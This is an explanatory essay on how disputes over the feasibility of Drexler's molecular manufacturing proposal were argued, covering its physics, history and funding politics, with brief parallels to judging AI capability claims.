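# How disputes over the feasibility of transformative technology get settled: molecular nanotechnology and claims about AI capability

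## What was claimed, and what "feasible" can mean

Molecular manufacturing is a proposed way to build products with machines that position reactive molecules so that each chemical bond forms at a chosen place. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler developed the idea in the 1980s. Nobody has built such a system, and for four decades scientists have disagreed about whether anybody could. For most of that time they relied on calculations, analogies with living cells and very few experiments. Disputes over artificial intelligence (AI) are difficult for a similar reason, because people often have to judge what a system will be able to do before anyone has built it.

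### A factory on a desk

The mature form of Drexler's proposal is the nanofactory, a fixed factory of molecular machinery small enough to stand on a desk. His technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) contains a worked example, which Freitas and Merkle, two long-standing advocates of the technology, summarise in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004). A solution of small organic molecules flows in, and a sorting mechanism selects the molecules it needs and orients them. Mills then bring the molecules together so that they react and grow into blocks of up to a micrometre, a thousandth of a millimetre. Robot arms join these blocks into larger blocks, and larger arms join those. The design has ten stages, each with bigger and slower machines than the one before, and takes about an hour to make a product some 20 centimetres across that weighs a kilogram. The factory would also weigh about a kilogram,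 so if it could make all its own parts, it could build a second factory in another hour.

Making chosen bonds by mechanical positioning is called mechanosynthesis. Drexler described the process for general readers in 1991. In his design, a thick, stubby arm holds a tool that carries a few reactive atoms. The arm presses the tool against the workpiece, two atoms snap across, and a mechanism inside the arm withdraws the spent tool and brings up a fresh one. The arm repeats this about a million times a second. Heat makes every molecular part vibrate, and a vibrating arm can put an atom in the wrong place, so Drexler made the arm very stiff. He put the resulting error rate at one in a trillion.

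The proposal needs a factory because a single arm would be far too slow. A kilogram of carbon holds about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so an arm placing a million atoms a second would need more than a trillion years to place them all. Finishing in an hour would take roughly 10¹⁶ arms. By Freitas and Merkle's account, thousands of arms would fit in a cubic micrometre, so all of them would fill no more than about 15 cubic centimetres. Drexler's design gives most of the small-scale work to mills instead, but the orders of magnitude are similar. In *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, Phoenix (2003) therefore treated the organisation of many small fabricators as an engineering problem separate from the chemistry.

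The idea of the nanofactory came after that of the assembler, which Drexler (1986) described in *Engines of Creation* as a molecular-scale device that guides chemical reactions by positioning the reacting molecules. He pictured a box with an arm a hundred atoms long, fed by conveyors and driven by instructions on a tape. The closest natural equivalent is the ribosome, the part of a living cell that builds proteins by adding amino acids one at a time in a coded order. Some readers feared that free-roaming assemblers would copy themselves and consume the living world, the "grey goo" scenario. By 2004, in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler was arguing that systems that do not copy themselves would do the job more simply and efficiently. Readers also thought he had promised a machine that could make anything. He had used the heading "universal assembler" but added that assemblers could not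 build everything that could exist.

The two books also differ in their standards of proof, as Drexler explained in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015). *Engines of Creation* covers whatever seemed likely to be possible in the long run. *Nanosystems* makes a more conservative case for a narrower range of machines and materials, so a fair criticism of *Engines of Creation* may not apply to it.

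### What "nanotechnology" came to mean

Most of what is now called nanotechnology has little to do with Drexler's proposal for molecular manufacturing. The National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI), the US federal programme that coordinates research funding in the area, defines nanotechnology as the understanding and control of matter between about 1 and 100 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). That definition includes carbon nanotubes and DNA origami, the folding of DNA strands into designed shapes. *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), Open Philanthropy's review of the field as a possible target for grants, points out that neither is molecular manufacturing, because neither allows anyone to program the production of large objects. It also notes that the NNI's federal budget for 2015 exceeded $1.5 billion and that no focused research effort towards molecular manufacturing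 existed. The NNI's budget is not evidence about Drexler's proposal, which is a different subject.

### The dispute in dates

On 29 December 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman gave a talk, published as *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* (1960), in which he asked what people could do if they could arrange atoms one by one. Drexler published his first paper on the subject, *Molecular Engineering*, in 1981 and *Engines of Creation* in 1986. In 1990 Donald Eigler and Erhard Schweizer of IBM reported moving single atoms with a scanning tunnelling microscope (STM), which uses the electric current between a surface and a very close probe to image the surface, and can also alter it. Eigler recalls in *Feynman's Vision* that Feynman's talk became famous only in the 1990s. Drexler's *Nanosystems* appeared in 1992, and the US government launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) in 2000.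 On 1 December 2003 *Chemical & Engineering News* printed an exchange of letters between Drexler and Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry who held that assemblers could not work. Britain's Royal Society dismissed molecular manufacturing in 2004, and a committee of the US National Academies reached no firm conclusion in 2006. Open Philanthropy still found no scientific consensus in 2015. In December 2025 Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues' *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, from the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies, described a new kind of microscope for building with atomic precision. In May 2026 the company's researchers reported using it to place and bond carbon at chosen sites on silicon, in Cowie, Deimert and colleagues' *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode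 STM*. Freitas and Merkle co-wrote both papers.

### Five levels of claim

"Feasible" can mean at least five things, and opponents in a feasibility dispute often mean different ones. The ordering below is meant for comparing such disputes, and none of the disputants used it. The entries are examples of claims, which may be true or false.

| Level | Molecular manufacturing | AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Physical law permits it | No law of physics forbids placing atoms one by one | No law of physics forbids a machine that programs as well as a skilled person |
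| 2. Someone has done it once | An instrument has bonded a chosen group of atoms at a chosen site | An AI system has finished, unaided, one job that takes a programmer a day |
| 3. It works reliably | Placement goes wrong once in a trillion operations | The system finishes 95 of every 100 such jobs |
| 4. It works at useful scale and cost | A desktop factory makes a kilogram of product in an hour at a competitive price | A company can hand over most of its programming for less than it pays its staff |
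| 5. It has the predicted consequences | Most homes have a nanofactory and material goods become very cheap | Software firms shed most of their programmers |

Feynman specified which level he meant. He said he was describing what people could do if the laws of physics are what physicists think, and he contrasted this with anti-gravity, which would need different laws. He was far less sure that anyone would want the result. By the time physicists could build a molecule atom by atom, he said, chemists would have learned to synthesise anything, "so that this will really be useless". These views are consistent, since a person can accept level 1 without hesitation and still doubt level 4.

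Some of the most far-reaching forecasts appear in *From Feynman to Nanofactories*, published by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded and later left. They include a nanofactory in every home, the end of industrial chemical pollution, and manufacturing costs close to those of raw materials and energy, at tens of cents per kilogram. The cost figure excludes intellectual property, law and regulation, and the institute suspects that product design might be the largest expense. The forecast could therefore fail for reasons unrelated to chemistry, even if a perfect nanofactory existed.

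Evidence for one level doesn't establish the next, and the step from level 2 to level 3 is the simplest example. One success proves that a thing can happen but gives almost no information about how often, since a method that works only one time in twenty can still work on the first attempt. Measuring reliability requires a count of successes and failures over many trials. Cowie and colleagues reported that their basic step, placing a pair of carbon atoms, worked in 184 of 197 attempts. That is 93%, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true success rates that fits the count) of 89% to 96%. A later step worked in 27 of 32 attempts, and with so few trials the interval is wider, from 68% to 93%.

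Those are good numbers for a short sequence in one laboratory, but errors compound over a long one. If each step works 93% of the time, and nobody can detect and repair a mistake, a run of a hundred steps finishes without a fault about once in a thousand tries. Drexler's error rate of one in a trillion is tens of billions of times lower than the rate in the May 2026 count. To show with 95% confidence that errors are rarer than one in a trillion, an experimenter needs about three trillion successes in a row. Drexler's imagined arm could run that test in five weeks, but an instrument that takes a minute over each placement would need more than five million years. For now, claims about reliability at that level rest on calculation, and people can argue about how good the calculation is.

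### Existence proofs and impossibility arguments

An existence proof is a working example, natural or built, which shows that something of its kind is possible. Feynman offered living cells as one. Cells are tiny, store information and manufacture substances, so the laws of physics must allow very small machines that do these things. He used the brain in the same way. No computer in 1959 could tell that a photograph showed a man, but the "little computer" in his head did so easily.

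How much an existence proof shows depends on how broadly "its kind" is defined. Ribosomes show that molecular machinery can build complex products from coded instructions, but they work in water and join amino acids into flexible chains that fold afterwards. A nanofactory would work in a dry environment and make hard solids such as diamond. Open Philanthropy quotes a summary from its interviews that calls biological machines a proof of concept for roughly, though not completely, analogous capabilities. Much of the technical argument over molecular manufacturing is about how close the analogy is.

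To refute a single design, a critic needs to find only one fatal fault in it. An impossibility argument must rule out every machine in a class, including designs that nobody has thought of yet. The usual way to do this is to prove a theorem, which applies only to machines that satisfy its premises.

Feynman's own example was the electron microscope. In 1936 the German physicist Otto Scherzer had proved that round electron lenses with steady fields always blur the image, and that no refinement could make the blur small enough. Feynman accepted the theorem but asked why the field had to be symmetrical, and put the question to his audience as an open challenge. Rose, who helped solve the problem, gives its history in *The Long-Lasting Struggle to Achieve Atomic-Resolution Microscopy*. Scherzer had already answered Feynman's question in print in 1947, twelve years before Feynman asked it. He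 showed that dropping any one premise of his theorem would in principle allow a correction, for instance by using lenses that are not round. In 1956 Gottfried Möllenstedt deliberately enlarged the blur until it outweighed every other fault, then used such a corrector to improve the resolution about sevenfold. Ordinary microscopes gained nothing, because mechanical and electrical instability limited them more than the lens did. Repeated attempts stalled for this reason, until funding agencies around the world refused to pay for more. In July 1997 Rose and his colleagues, with money from the Volkswagen Foundation, used a corrector to bring a microscope's resolution limit down from 0.24 to about 0.12 nanometres.

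Lens correction reached level 1 of the five-level scale in 1947 and level 2 in 1956, and it became useful 41 years after that. The 1936 theorem was correct, but it applied to only one class of lens, and the decades of failure came from problems it did not cover. This single case happened to end well, so it does not show how often stubborn proposers are right.

### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines which side must produce evidence, and what everyone else should believe until it does. Official reviewers of molecular manufacturing mostly placed that burden on the proposers. The Royal Society reported that it had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. The National Academies committee, by Open Philanthropy's reading, identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations but would not treat them as a reliable guide to what future factories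 could do.

Both positions look more reasonable at some levels than at others. A lack of published demonstrations is an excellent reason not to assert level 3 but a weak reason to deny level 1. The fairest rule is probably that whoever makes a claim carries the burden of proof for the level claimed. This includes anyone who claims that something is impossible, and proving impossibility is a heavy burden. The decision at hand also matters, since a modest probability can justify funding a first experiment but not planning a national economy around the result.

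A long absence of results is harder to interpret. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that the lack of agreement about feasibility was holding the research back. Richard Jones, a physicist at the University of Sheffield and one of his better-informed critics, thought progress had been slow mainly because the science is hard. How much the missing results count against the proposal depends on how many capable people worked on the relevant problems and got stuck.

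Dario Amodei, then a scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy and now the head of the AI company Anthropic, took part in the January 2015 conversation with Drexler. Far more money depends on the same questions in AI. Investors pay for data centres based on forecasts of what AI systems will do, and legislators write rules whose force depends on what the systems can already do. An investor who pays for level 4 because of one impressive success may lose a fortune, and a legislator who concludes from an embarrassing failure that the capability does not exist may leave a real danger unregulated. Unlike molecular manufacturing systems, AI systems already exist, and a tester can often run the same task hundreds of times in an afternoon. That makes levels 2 and 3 much easier to check than they ever were for Drexler's arm, so most of the hard disagreement is about levels 4 and 5.

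## 1959 to 1992: the technical case for molecular manufacturing

Feynman's 1959 talk made the basic claim but gave no workable route to it. He saw nothing in the principles of physics against "maneuvering things atom by atom" (quoted in Freitas, 1999, *Nanomedicine, Volume I*). He imagined a chemist writing down a molecule and a physicist making it by putting the atoms where the chemist said. He suggested reaching that scale by having ordinary machines make smaller machines, which would make still smaller ones.

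He also calculated that an engineer could shrink a car about 4,000 times, to a millimetre across. He assumed that the parts of a full-size car must fit to within 4/10,000 of an inch, and that those of a miniature car could fit to within ten atoms. A car designed with looser tolerances could be smaller, but a millimetre is about a million times the width of a small molecule. Any method that works down from large machines handles atoms in bulk, and as the parts shrink, the graininess of matter causes flaws.

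### A route through proteins

In 1981 Drexler, then at the Space Systems Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), proposed starting with molecules instead. His four-page paper *Molecular Engineering*, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, begins from the fact that living cells already make parts to atomic specifications. Chemists could by then write a gene and put it into a bacterium, whose ribosomes would make the protein it encoded. Proteins with complementary surfaces also bind to each other in solution. The ribosome forms this way from more than 50 proteins, even in a test tube. Anyone who could design proteins could therefore have bacteria make the parts of a machine and let the parts assemble themselves.

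The obvious objection was that chemists in 1981 could not predict how a protein would fold from its sequence of amino acids. Drexler replied that design is easier than prediction, because an engineer needs only some proteins that fold predictably, while a scientist has to explain every natural one. A chain of 1,000 amino acids can have about 10¹³⁰⁰ sequences. If only one in 10⁷⁰⁰ of them folded predictably, the engineer would still have 10⁶⁰⁰ to choose from.

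The folds of natural proteins are also unusually hard to predict. Evolution doesn't select for predictable folds. It keeps any protein that folds well enough to work, so mutations accumulate until the protein is only just stable. A designer can aim for much more stability.

Drexler then found molecular counterparts for most of the parts of a factory. Collagen serves as cable, the bacterial flagellum has a reversible rotary motor, a single chemical bond can act as a bearing, and the binding site of an enzyme works as a clamp. From such parts engineers could build protein machines that hold molecules in place and make them react. Proteins need water and moderate temperatures, so the main task of these machines would be to build a second generation out of compact solids with strong bonds in all three dimensions. The second generation could work at low pressure or at extreme temperatures, and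 could use chemicals too reactive to survive in water.

To deny all this, Drexler argued, a critic had to maintain that protein design would stay infeasible indefinitely, that complex machines cannot be made of proteins, or that protein machines cannot build the second generation. He was proved right about protein design fairly soon. By 1988 he could point to alpha-4, a small protein that the chemist William DeGrado and his colleagues had designed from scratch while the prediction problem remained unsolved. Its stability was 22 kilocalories per mole, against 4 to 9 for typical natural proteins of similar size. In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, the anniversary edition of his first book, Drexler (2006) wrote that designing and making a new protein took weeks. Cells are good evidence that complex machines can be made of proteins.

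The step from protein machines to hard ones had much less support. Drexler defended it in a single sentence in his list of replies, citing the achievements of organic chemistry and the ability of molecular machines to control where a reaction happens. This is a reason to think the step possible, but the sentence doesn't identify a first hard component or a protein machine that could make one.

He had a better answer to people who asked why life had never evolved such machinery. By the same reasoning, he wrote, bone must be a better structural material than graphite composite, and the wheel must be useless. Evolution can produce only what it can reach in small steps. This answers the argument that such machinery must be impossible because it never evolved, but in making the reply he also conceded that nature offers no example of the second generation.

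### Arguing from known physics

*Engines of Creation* (1986) presented the argument to general readers and extended it to assemblers that copy themselves. Drexler later blamed the book's popularity for much of the hostility to his work. He gave the detailed calculations in his doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991), and a year later in *Nanosystems*. His adviser was Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, and MIT's catalogue lists the thesis under the Department of Architecture.

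Drexler called his method "theoretical applied science" or "exploratory engineering". It means working out what known physical law would allow people to build, whether or not they yet have the tools. In a passage that the economist Robin Hanson quotes in *My Critique Of Drexler* on Overcoming Bias, Drexler describes its subject as "the timeless implications of known physical law", rather than what people will do and when.

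In outline, an analyst using this method picks a job that a factory needs done, such as turning a shaft or holding a molecule still, and looks for a structure that could do it and whose behaviour can be predicted with textbook physics. The analyst rules out designs that depend on poorly understood effects, however promising, uses pessimistic values for uncertain numbers, and finally checks that the parts would work together. The result is a lower bound on performance, so the analysis would still hold if a real machine had a quite different design and worked much better.

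Almost everything in *Nanosystems* is made of diamond-like solids that nobody knew how to shape at that scale, which puzzles many chemists. Drexler explained the choice in 2013 in *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing*. A rigid lattice can hardly change shape, so small errors in the assumed forces between atoms make little difference to a simulation. A protein in water can take up an enormous number of shapes with nearly equal energies, so the same small errors can ruin the prediction. Researchers therefore had to choose between starting from things they could make, as the 1981 paper did, and designing things they could model with confidence, as Drexler did in *Nanosystems*.

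Exploratory engineering fits neither science nor ordinary engineering. In a passage that Futurismic's *Science vs. engineering* reproduces, Drexler distinguishes the two by purpose. He calls work science if its intended result is knowledge, and engineering if its intended result is a new product or process. Exploratory engineering seeks knowledge about products that nobody can make. Scientists normally test theories by experiment and engineers test designs by building them, but neither could do so here. The US committee that reviewed the work in 2006 had this difficulty. In a remark that Open Philanthropy quotes, it placed Drexler's questions "outside the mainstream" of both conventional science and conventional engineering. Phoenix, writing for Nanotechnology Now, defended the method as a bridge between the two fields.

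Confidence in such an argument depends partly on whether each subsystem has alternative designs. If a factory needs twelve kinds of subsystem, an analyst is 90% sure of each, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all twelve work is only 28%. If the analyst instead has two separate designs for each subsystem, each with a 90% chance of working, at least one is 99% likely to work, and the chance for the whole factory rises to 89%. Minsky recommended something like this in his foreword to *Engines of Creation*, where he wrote that each important step needs several different supports before the next one begins. *Nanosystems* accordingly covers several strategies for making diamond, although one would be enough.

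The weak point is the assumption that the strategies are independent. If diamond surfaces behave in a way that nobody has foreseen, all the strategies for making diamond may fail together. Drexler knew of this general danger. His advice to students, printed in the anniversary edition, was to trust a conclusion when physical calculation, known machines and biology all support it, and to remember that with only a rough analogy or a crude calculation "you may well be wrong".

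Drexler also appealed to precedent. In his open letter to Smalley, he compared his studies to work on spaceflight before Sputnik and to calculations of nuclear chain reactions before the Manhattan Project. He often cited Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the Russian who worked out the principles of space rockets around 1900. These examples are a selected sample, because people remember the theorists whose ideas eventually worked. Tsiolkovsky also had an advantage over Drexler, since gunpowder rockets had existed for centuries and nobody doubted that a rocket could propel itself.

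### How far heat moves a tool

The central calculation in the case is of how far heat makes the tool shake, and therefore how stiff the arm has to be.

Treat the arm and its tool as a spring. Its stiffness, *k*ₛ, is the force needed to push the tip sideways by a given distance, in newtons per metre (N/m). Pushing the tip a distance *x* stores an energy of ½*k*ₛ*x*². Statistical mechanics fixes the average energy that heat gives to such a spring at ½*kT*, where *T* is the absolute temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Setting the two equal gives the typical spread of the tip's position in any one direction:

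σ = √(*kT* / *k*ₛ)

At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, *kT* is 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Freitas takes 10 N/m as a typical stiffness for a diamond-like part a few nanometres in size. These values give a spread of 0.02 nanometres, about an eighth of the distance between neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond.

The spread is an average, and errors occur on the rare occasions when the tip strays much further. Drexler's typical tolerance is 0.15 nanometres, close to the length of a carbon–carbon bond. Displacing a 10 N/m spring that far takes 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, about 27 times *kT*. The probability of finding a system with that much extra energy falls exponentially as the energy rises, in proportion to the Boltzmann factor, which here is e⁻²⁷, or about 10⁻¹². For a tip that is equally stiff in both sideways directions, this factor is exactly the fraction of the time that the tip spends more than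 0.15 nanometres from its target, which is where the figure of one in a trillion comes from.

Because the stiffness sits inside an exponential, small changes in it have enormous effects:

| Stiffness | Typical spread at 300 K | Energy of a 0.15 nm miss | Chance of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 N/m | 0.064 nm | 2.7 *kT* | 1 in 15 |
| 5 N/m | 0.029 nm | 14 *kT* | 1 in 800,000 |
| 10 N/m | 0.020 nm | 27 *kT* | 1 in 600 billion |
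| 20 N/m | 0.014 nm | 54 *kT* | 1 in 4 × 10²³ |

Drexler's 2013 summary uses the bottom row of the table. He calls for an energy barrier of more than 50 *kT* against unwanted movements and says that careful design can usually provide the required stiffness of 20 N/m. But he gives an error rate of about 10⁻¹⁵ for assembly operations, far higher than the rate in the bottom row. *Nanosystems* contains an outline design for a stiff arm of about four million atoms. According to Freitas and Merkle, its calculated chance of hitting the wrong end of a carbon double bond is also 10⁻¹⁵.

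Two common worries, that gas molecules would knock a tiny machine off course and that quantum uncertainty would blur the positions of its atoms, turn out to be minor. At equilibrium, a gas molecule is as likely to take energy from the machine as to give it some, so collisions don't increase the size of the machine's vibration. Quantum uncertainty blurs the positions of atomic nuclei much less than those of the far lighter electrons. Freitas estimated the blur for a bonded carbon atom at about 0.015 nanometres. He left out a factor of 2π and so overstated it by about two and a half times, and correcting the error strengthens his conclusion.

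At an error rate of one in a trillion, a kilogram of carbon would still contain about 50 trillion misplaced atoms. But the factory builds in blocks, so it can discard a flawed block before joining it to anything else, provided it can detect the flaw. A cube of diamond one micrometre across holds about 1.8 × 10¹¹ atoms, so at one error in a trillion about one block in six would have a flaw. At one error in 10¹⁵, fewer than one in 5,000 would. Drexler had already suggested rejecting faulty parts in 1981, and noted that some cells copy DNA with only about one error in 10¹¹ because they check the copy for mistakes.

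### What the calculation leaves to chemistry

The spring calculation is elementary physics and is correct for the spring it describes. Whether it gives the real error rate depends on several assumptions behind it.

The stiffness requirement applies to the whole chain from the base of the arm to the reacting atoms, and the softest part limits the stiffness of the whole. If a 20 N/m arm holds a tool with a stiffness of 5 N/m, the combined stiffness is only 4 N/m, and the chance of a miss rises to about one in 50,000. The last few atoms of the tool and the patch of surface under them must therefore be stiff as well as the arm.

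The tolerance of 0.15 nanometres rests on the chemical assumption that a tool anywhere within that distance of its target will make the right bond. If some reaction goes wrong at half that distance, a miss takes only a quarter as much energy, and even the 10 N/m arm fails about once in 900 attempts. The true tolerance has to be calculated with quantum chemistry or measured by experiment, separately for each reaction.

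Most importantly, the calculation assumes that a correctly positioned tool will produce the intended reaction. The reaction has to happen in the time available, which is less than a microsecond at a million operations a second. It also must not reverse. To keep the chance of spontaneous reversal down to one in a trillion, the reaction must release roughly 28 *kT*, about a fifth of the energy of a carbon–carbon bond, which many reactions do easily. Finally, no other reaction can happen instead. The tool might leave the wrong fragment behind, a tip atom might bond to the surface and break off, or the surface might rearrange itself after the tool has gone. All of these can happen even when the tool is in exactly the right position, and heat promotes unwanted reactions as readily as wanted ones.

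*Nanosystems* deals with these matters in two other chapters, on errors and on mechanosynthesis. Drexler goes through the kinds of reactive molecule a tool might carry and the ways force could make or break a bond, then proposes sequences of steps for building diamond. His evidence comes mostly from solution chemistry and quantum-chemical calculations. He could reasonably argue that holding two molecules in a fixed position makes their reaction easier to calculate, since they have fewer ways to approach each other. But in 1992 nobody had carried out any of these steps with a positioned tool. The figure of 10⁻¹² is therefore best read as an upper limit on one source of error, not as a prediction of how often a working machine would fail. It does refute the argument that heat alone makes precise placement impossible at room temperature.

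### Why smaller machines work faster

A machine a million times smaller can run about a million times faster. Feynman noticed the reason in 1959, when he pointed out that a shrunken flywheel suffers the same stress as the original only if it spins faster in proportion. The strength of a material limits how fast its parts can move, and that limit, in metres per second, is the same for large and small parts. At one metre per second, an arm takes a second to swing through a metre, while an arm one-millionth the size takes a microsecond to swing through a micrometre.

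Productivity follows the same rule. If machines handle parts in proportion to their size, one that cycles a million times faster processes its own weight a million times faster. An arm made of four million atoms that places a million atoms a second handles as many atoms as it contains every four seconds. The 10¹⁶ or so arms needed to make a kilogram in an hour would weigh about a gram in total.

Drexler's proposal did not require molecules to move at extreme speeds. In a later conversation with Open Philanthropy, he described them moving through a nanofactory at 10 centimetres per second, slower than a person walks. With the molecules spaced a nanometre apart, each processing device would still carry out 100 million reactions a second.

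The advantage shrinks as the parts grow. The largest blocks in the factory are centimetres across, and large, slow arms have to move them. Drexler concluded that a complete factory would produce about as much, for its weight, as the final assembly stage of a conventional one. That claim is much more modest than a millionfold gain, and it explains how both figures can appear on the same list.

The first page of *Nanosystems* lists specifications for devices that "appear to be both physically possible and practically realizable", as quoted by Rintamaki (2024) in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*. Drexler gives a positioning precision of about 0.1 nanometres and more than a million operations per second for each device. A factory assembles a kilogram of product in under 10⁴ seconds, or two hours and 47 minutes, and can double the stock of production equipment in the same time. Phoenix (2005),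 in *Developing Molecular Manufacturing*, estimated that an inkjet printer takes about as long to print its own weight in ink. More startling entries include a computer that carries out 10¹⁶ instructions per second per watt and a cooling system that removes 100,000 watts from a cubic centimetre. The book also gives the strength of its materials as 5 × 10¹⁰ gigapascals, which is a billion times too high. Drexler later told Open Philanthropy that this was a misprint for pascals.

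Parts this small also break. Freitas, drawing on *Nanosystems*, estimates that several per cent of well-designed machines one micrometre across would fail each year, mostly because of background radiation. A factory containing ten trillion such machines would lose about a billion every day. It would need spare machines throughout and a way to route work around the failed ones, and Drexler's analysis includes both requirements.

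### What the ribosome shows

Drexler answered people who doubted the whole idea mainly by pointing to the ribosome. His 2013 summary breaks fabrication into five operations: binding reactive molecules, positioning them, directing a reaction to a chosen site, carrying out a programmed sequence of such reactions, and building complex structures that include new devices. He says ribosomes do all five. They join amino acids that other molecules have already activated, in the order that a strand of RNA specifies, and some of the chains become parts of new ribosomes.

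Biology is an existence proof that programmed molecular assembly is possible and that heat and quantum effects do not always prevent it.

The ribosome is weaker evidence for the rest of the proposal than it first appears. It always adds the next block to the growing end of a chain, so its program only has to specify which block comes next. A nanofactory would also have to choose where on the surface of a solid to place each block. The ribosome does not depend on stiffness either, and the encyclopedia AccessScience lists low stiffness among the limitations of biological molecules. These molecules get their accuracy from surfaces that fit the right partner better than the wrong one, and often from a second check. Because the ribosome solves the problem of heat without relying on stiffness, it cannot confirm the spring calculation.

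The other numbers in the case also have biological precedents, but they come from different systems. *Molecular Engineering* cites fast enzymes that complete a reaction in a millionth of a second, which matches the speed on Drexler's list. Such an enzyme repeats one reaction on whatever small molecule drifts in, without following a program. A bacterial ribosome, which does follow a program, adds only about twenty amino acids a second. DNA copying has the low error rate, and the flagellum has the rotary motor. No natural system combines all these properties, and none works in a vacuum.

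In a cell, random motion in the water carries molecules to where they are needed and turns them until they fit, without machinery. Drexler acknowledged to Open Philanthropy that a dry factory has to do all of this mechanically, and he recommended keeping the solvent for as long as possible. But a dry machine can use the fragments needed to build diamond, which are so reactive that water would destroy them. Smalley later made enzymes' dependence on water one of his main objections. In *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, on Soft Machines, Jones accepted that cells prove nanoscale machines are possible, but he doubted that this proof extended to hard machinery. Nature has no working example of a dry, stiff factory, so the case for one depends on calculation.

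### What *Nanosystems* left undemonstrated

The book contains no complete design for a factory or an assembler, as Drexler's allies acknowledged. Freitas and Merkle call it a persuasive argument for feasibility that provides no design, and Kurzweil writes in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly* that nobody had since fully specified an assembler. Drexler worked out some small parts, such as bearings, atom by atom. For larger ones, including the four-million-atom arm, he used models that treat a component as a continuous solid with corrections for its atomic surface. These models are good enough to estimate stiffness or friction but not detailed enough to build from.

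Experiments were even scarcer. When Eigler and Schweizer spelled "IBM" in 1990, they used 35 xenon atoms on a nickel surface cooled to four degrees above absolute zero. Xenon hardly reacts with anything, and the atoms were only weakly held to the metal. The work showed that an instrument could put atoms where its operators wanted them. Drexler's machines would also have to make strong bonds, in three dimensions and at room temperature, and then repeat the process with a fresh tool. More than a decade after *Nanosystems*, the Nanofactory Collaboration, a group of the technology's supporters, still kept a list of unsolved technical problems, the longest part of which concerned the mechanosynthesis of diamond.

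The route from existing laboratories to the first factory was also only a sketch. The last chapter of *Nanosystems* works backwards from a desktop factory. Smaller, simpler machines working in an inert environment would have to come first, preceded by cruder machines working in liquid, and before those a way to assemble molecular building blocks with the methods of the early 1990s. Drexler had covered the move from liquid to an inert environment in one sentence in 1981. In 2015 he told Open Philanthropy that he had still not written about it extensively, beyond suggesting that engineers could introduce mechanical transport while the machines were still in solution and then reduce the solvent as convenient.

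## 1986 to 2003: publicity, federal money and the exclusion of Drexler's proposal

By 1992, when Drexler published his detailed calculations, molecular manufacturing already had a popular following and a growing number of irritated critics. Over the next eleven years, hardly anyone ran an experiment relevant to his proposal. During that time the US government began to spend heavily on research labelled nanotechnology, and many people gained a financial or professional stake in whether the public associated that research with Drexler.

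### An audience before a field

*Engines of Creation* reached the general public in 1986, six years before *Nanosystems*. That year, Drexler and his wife, Christine Peterson, founded the Foresight Institute in Palo Alto, California, to organise discussion of the technology and its effects on society. About 150 people came to its first conference in October 1989, according to MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999). More than half of the talks dealt with policy, the theory of computation, social consequences and Drexler's own ideas.

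Few people in these discussions asked whether the machines could work. Four years after *Engines of Creation* was published, the magazine *Whole Earth Review* printed a technical critique by the science journalist Simson Garfinkel (1990). The magazine's editors wrote that the debate so far had treated the technology as inevitable and that there had been no public criticism of the science.

The historian Patrick McCray's *Will Small be Beautiful* (2005) describes how scientists and journalists reacted to the publicity. In 1991 the journal *Science* called Drexler "the apostle of nanotechnology" and quoted a critic who thought "nanoreligion" was a better name for the subject. The chemist David E. H. Jones, reviewing a popular book about nanotechnology, wrote that it belonged in the "freak-show" of boundless technical optimism until somebody answered the scientific questions. Gary Stix, a staff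 writer at *Scientific American*, published a highly critical article in 1996. Some critics also complained that Drexler was drawing attention, and possibly money, away from laboratory researchers.

Drexler was not taking federal money. At Foresight's conference in November 1998, he said he had never been refused a federal grant because "I haven't applied for any". MIT Technology Review took the line as a joke, but it meant that no federal reviewers had turned his proposal down. His lack of grants is therefore not evidence that experts had examined the idea and rejected it, or that the government was suppressing it.

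Foresight's own money did little to fill the gap. In 1996 the institute announced a $250,000 prize for the first person to build both a nanoscale robotic arm and a nanoscale computing device (Smith 1998, *A Policy Framework for Developing a National Nanotechnology Program*). Because the prize would be paid only after success, it could not support a chemist through the first uncertain years of work on mechanosynthesis.

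The 1998 conference was respectable. Steven Chu, a Nobel laureate in physics, gave the main address, and more than 120 of the roughly 300 people attending came from universities or government laboratories. In his speech, Drexler attacked his critics, denied that there was any real controversy, and said that nobody had yet given him a valid technical criticism. He also called it a "national disgrace" that the US health system did not provide cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Nobody in the audience challenged him, but several researchers told the magazine that they wanted to talk about experiments instead. George Whitesides, a Harvard chemist and a pioneer of molecular self-assembly, thought enthusiasm for Drexler's ideas had if anything declined as real expertise grew. Smalley said Drexler's books had had a tremendous effect on the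 field, but that Drexler was now "almost a bystander" at his own conferences.

### How the NNI won its money

The campaign for a federal programme came from inside the government. Mihail Roco, a mechanical engineer, joined the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university research, in 1990. He helped set up a small programme there on nanometre-sized particles, with funding of about $3 million in 1991. Staff from several agencies began meeting regularly in November 1996 to compare their work, according to the National Research Council's *Small Wonders, Endless Frontiers* (2002). A workshop on foreign competition followed in 1997. One participant later told McCray that some scientists there were uncomfortable because Roco seemed to have decided in advance that the United States was doing too little.

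In March 1999 Roco spent two hours presenting a plan worth about $500 million to Neal Lane, President Clinton's science adviser, and Thomas Kalil, a White House economic policy official. Both became advocates. In *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*, written with Kalil, Lane recalls that the two offered to fight for the increase if a science agency asked for more nanoscale funding than the White House budget office had advised. Every agency with work at that scale therefore had a reason to present it as nanotechnology.

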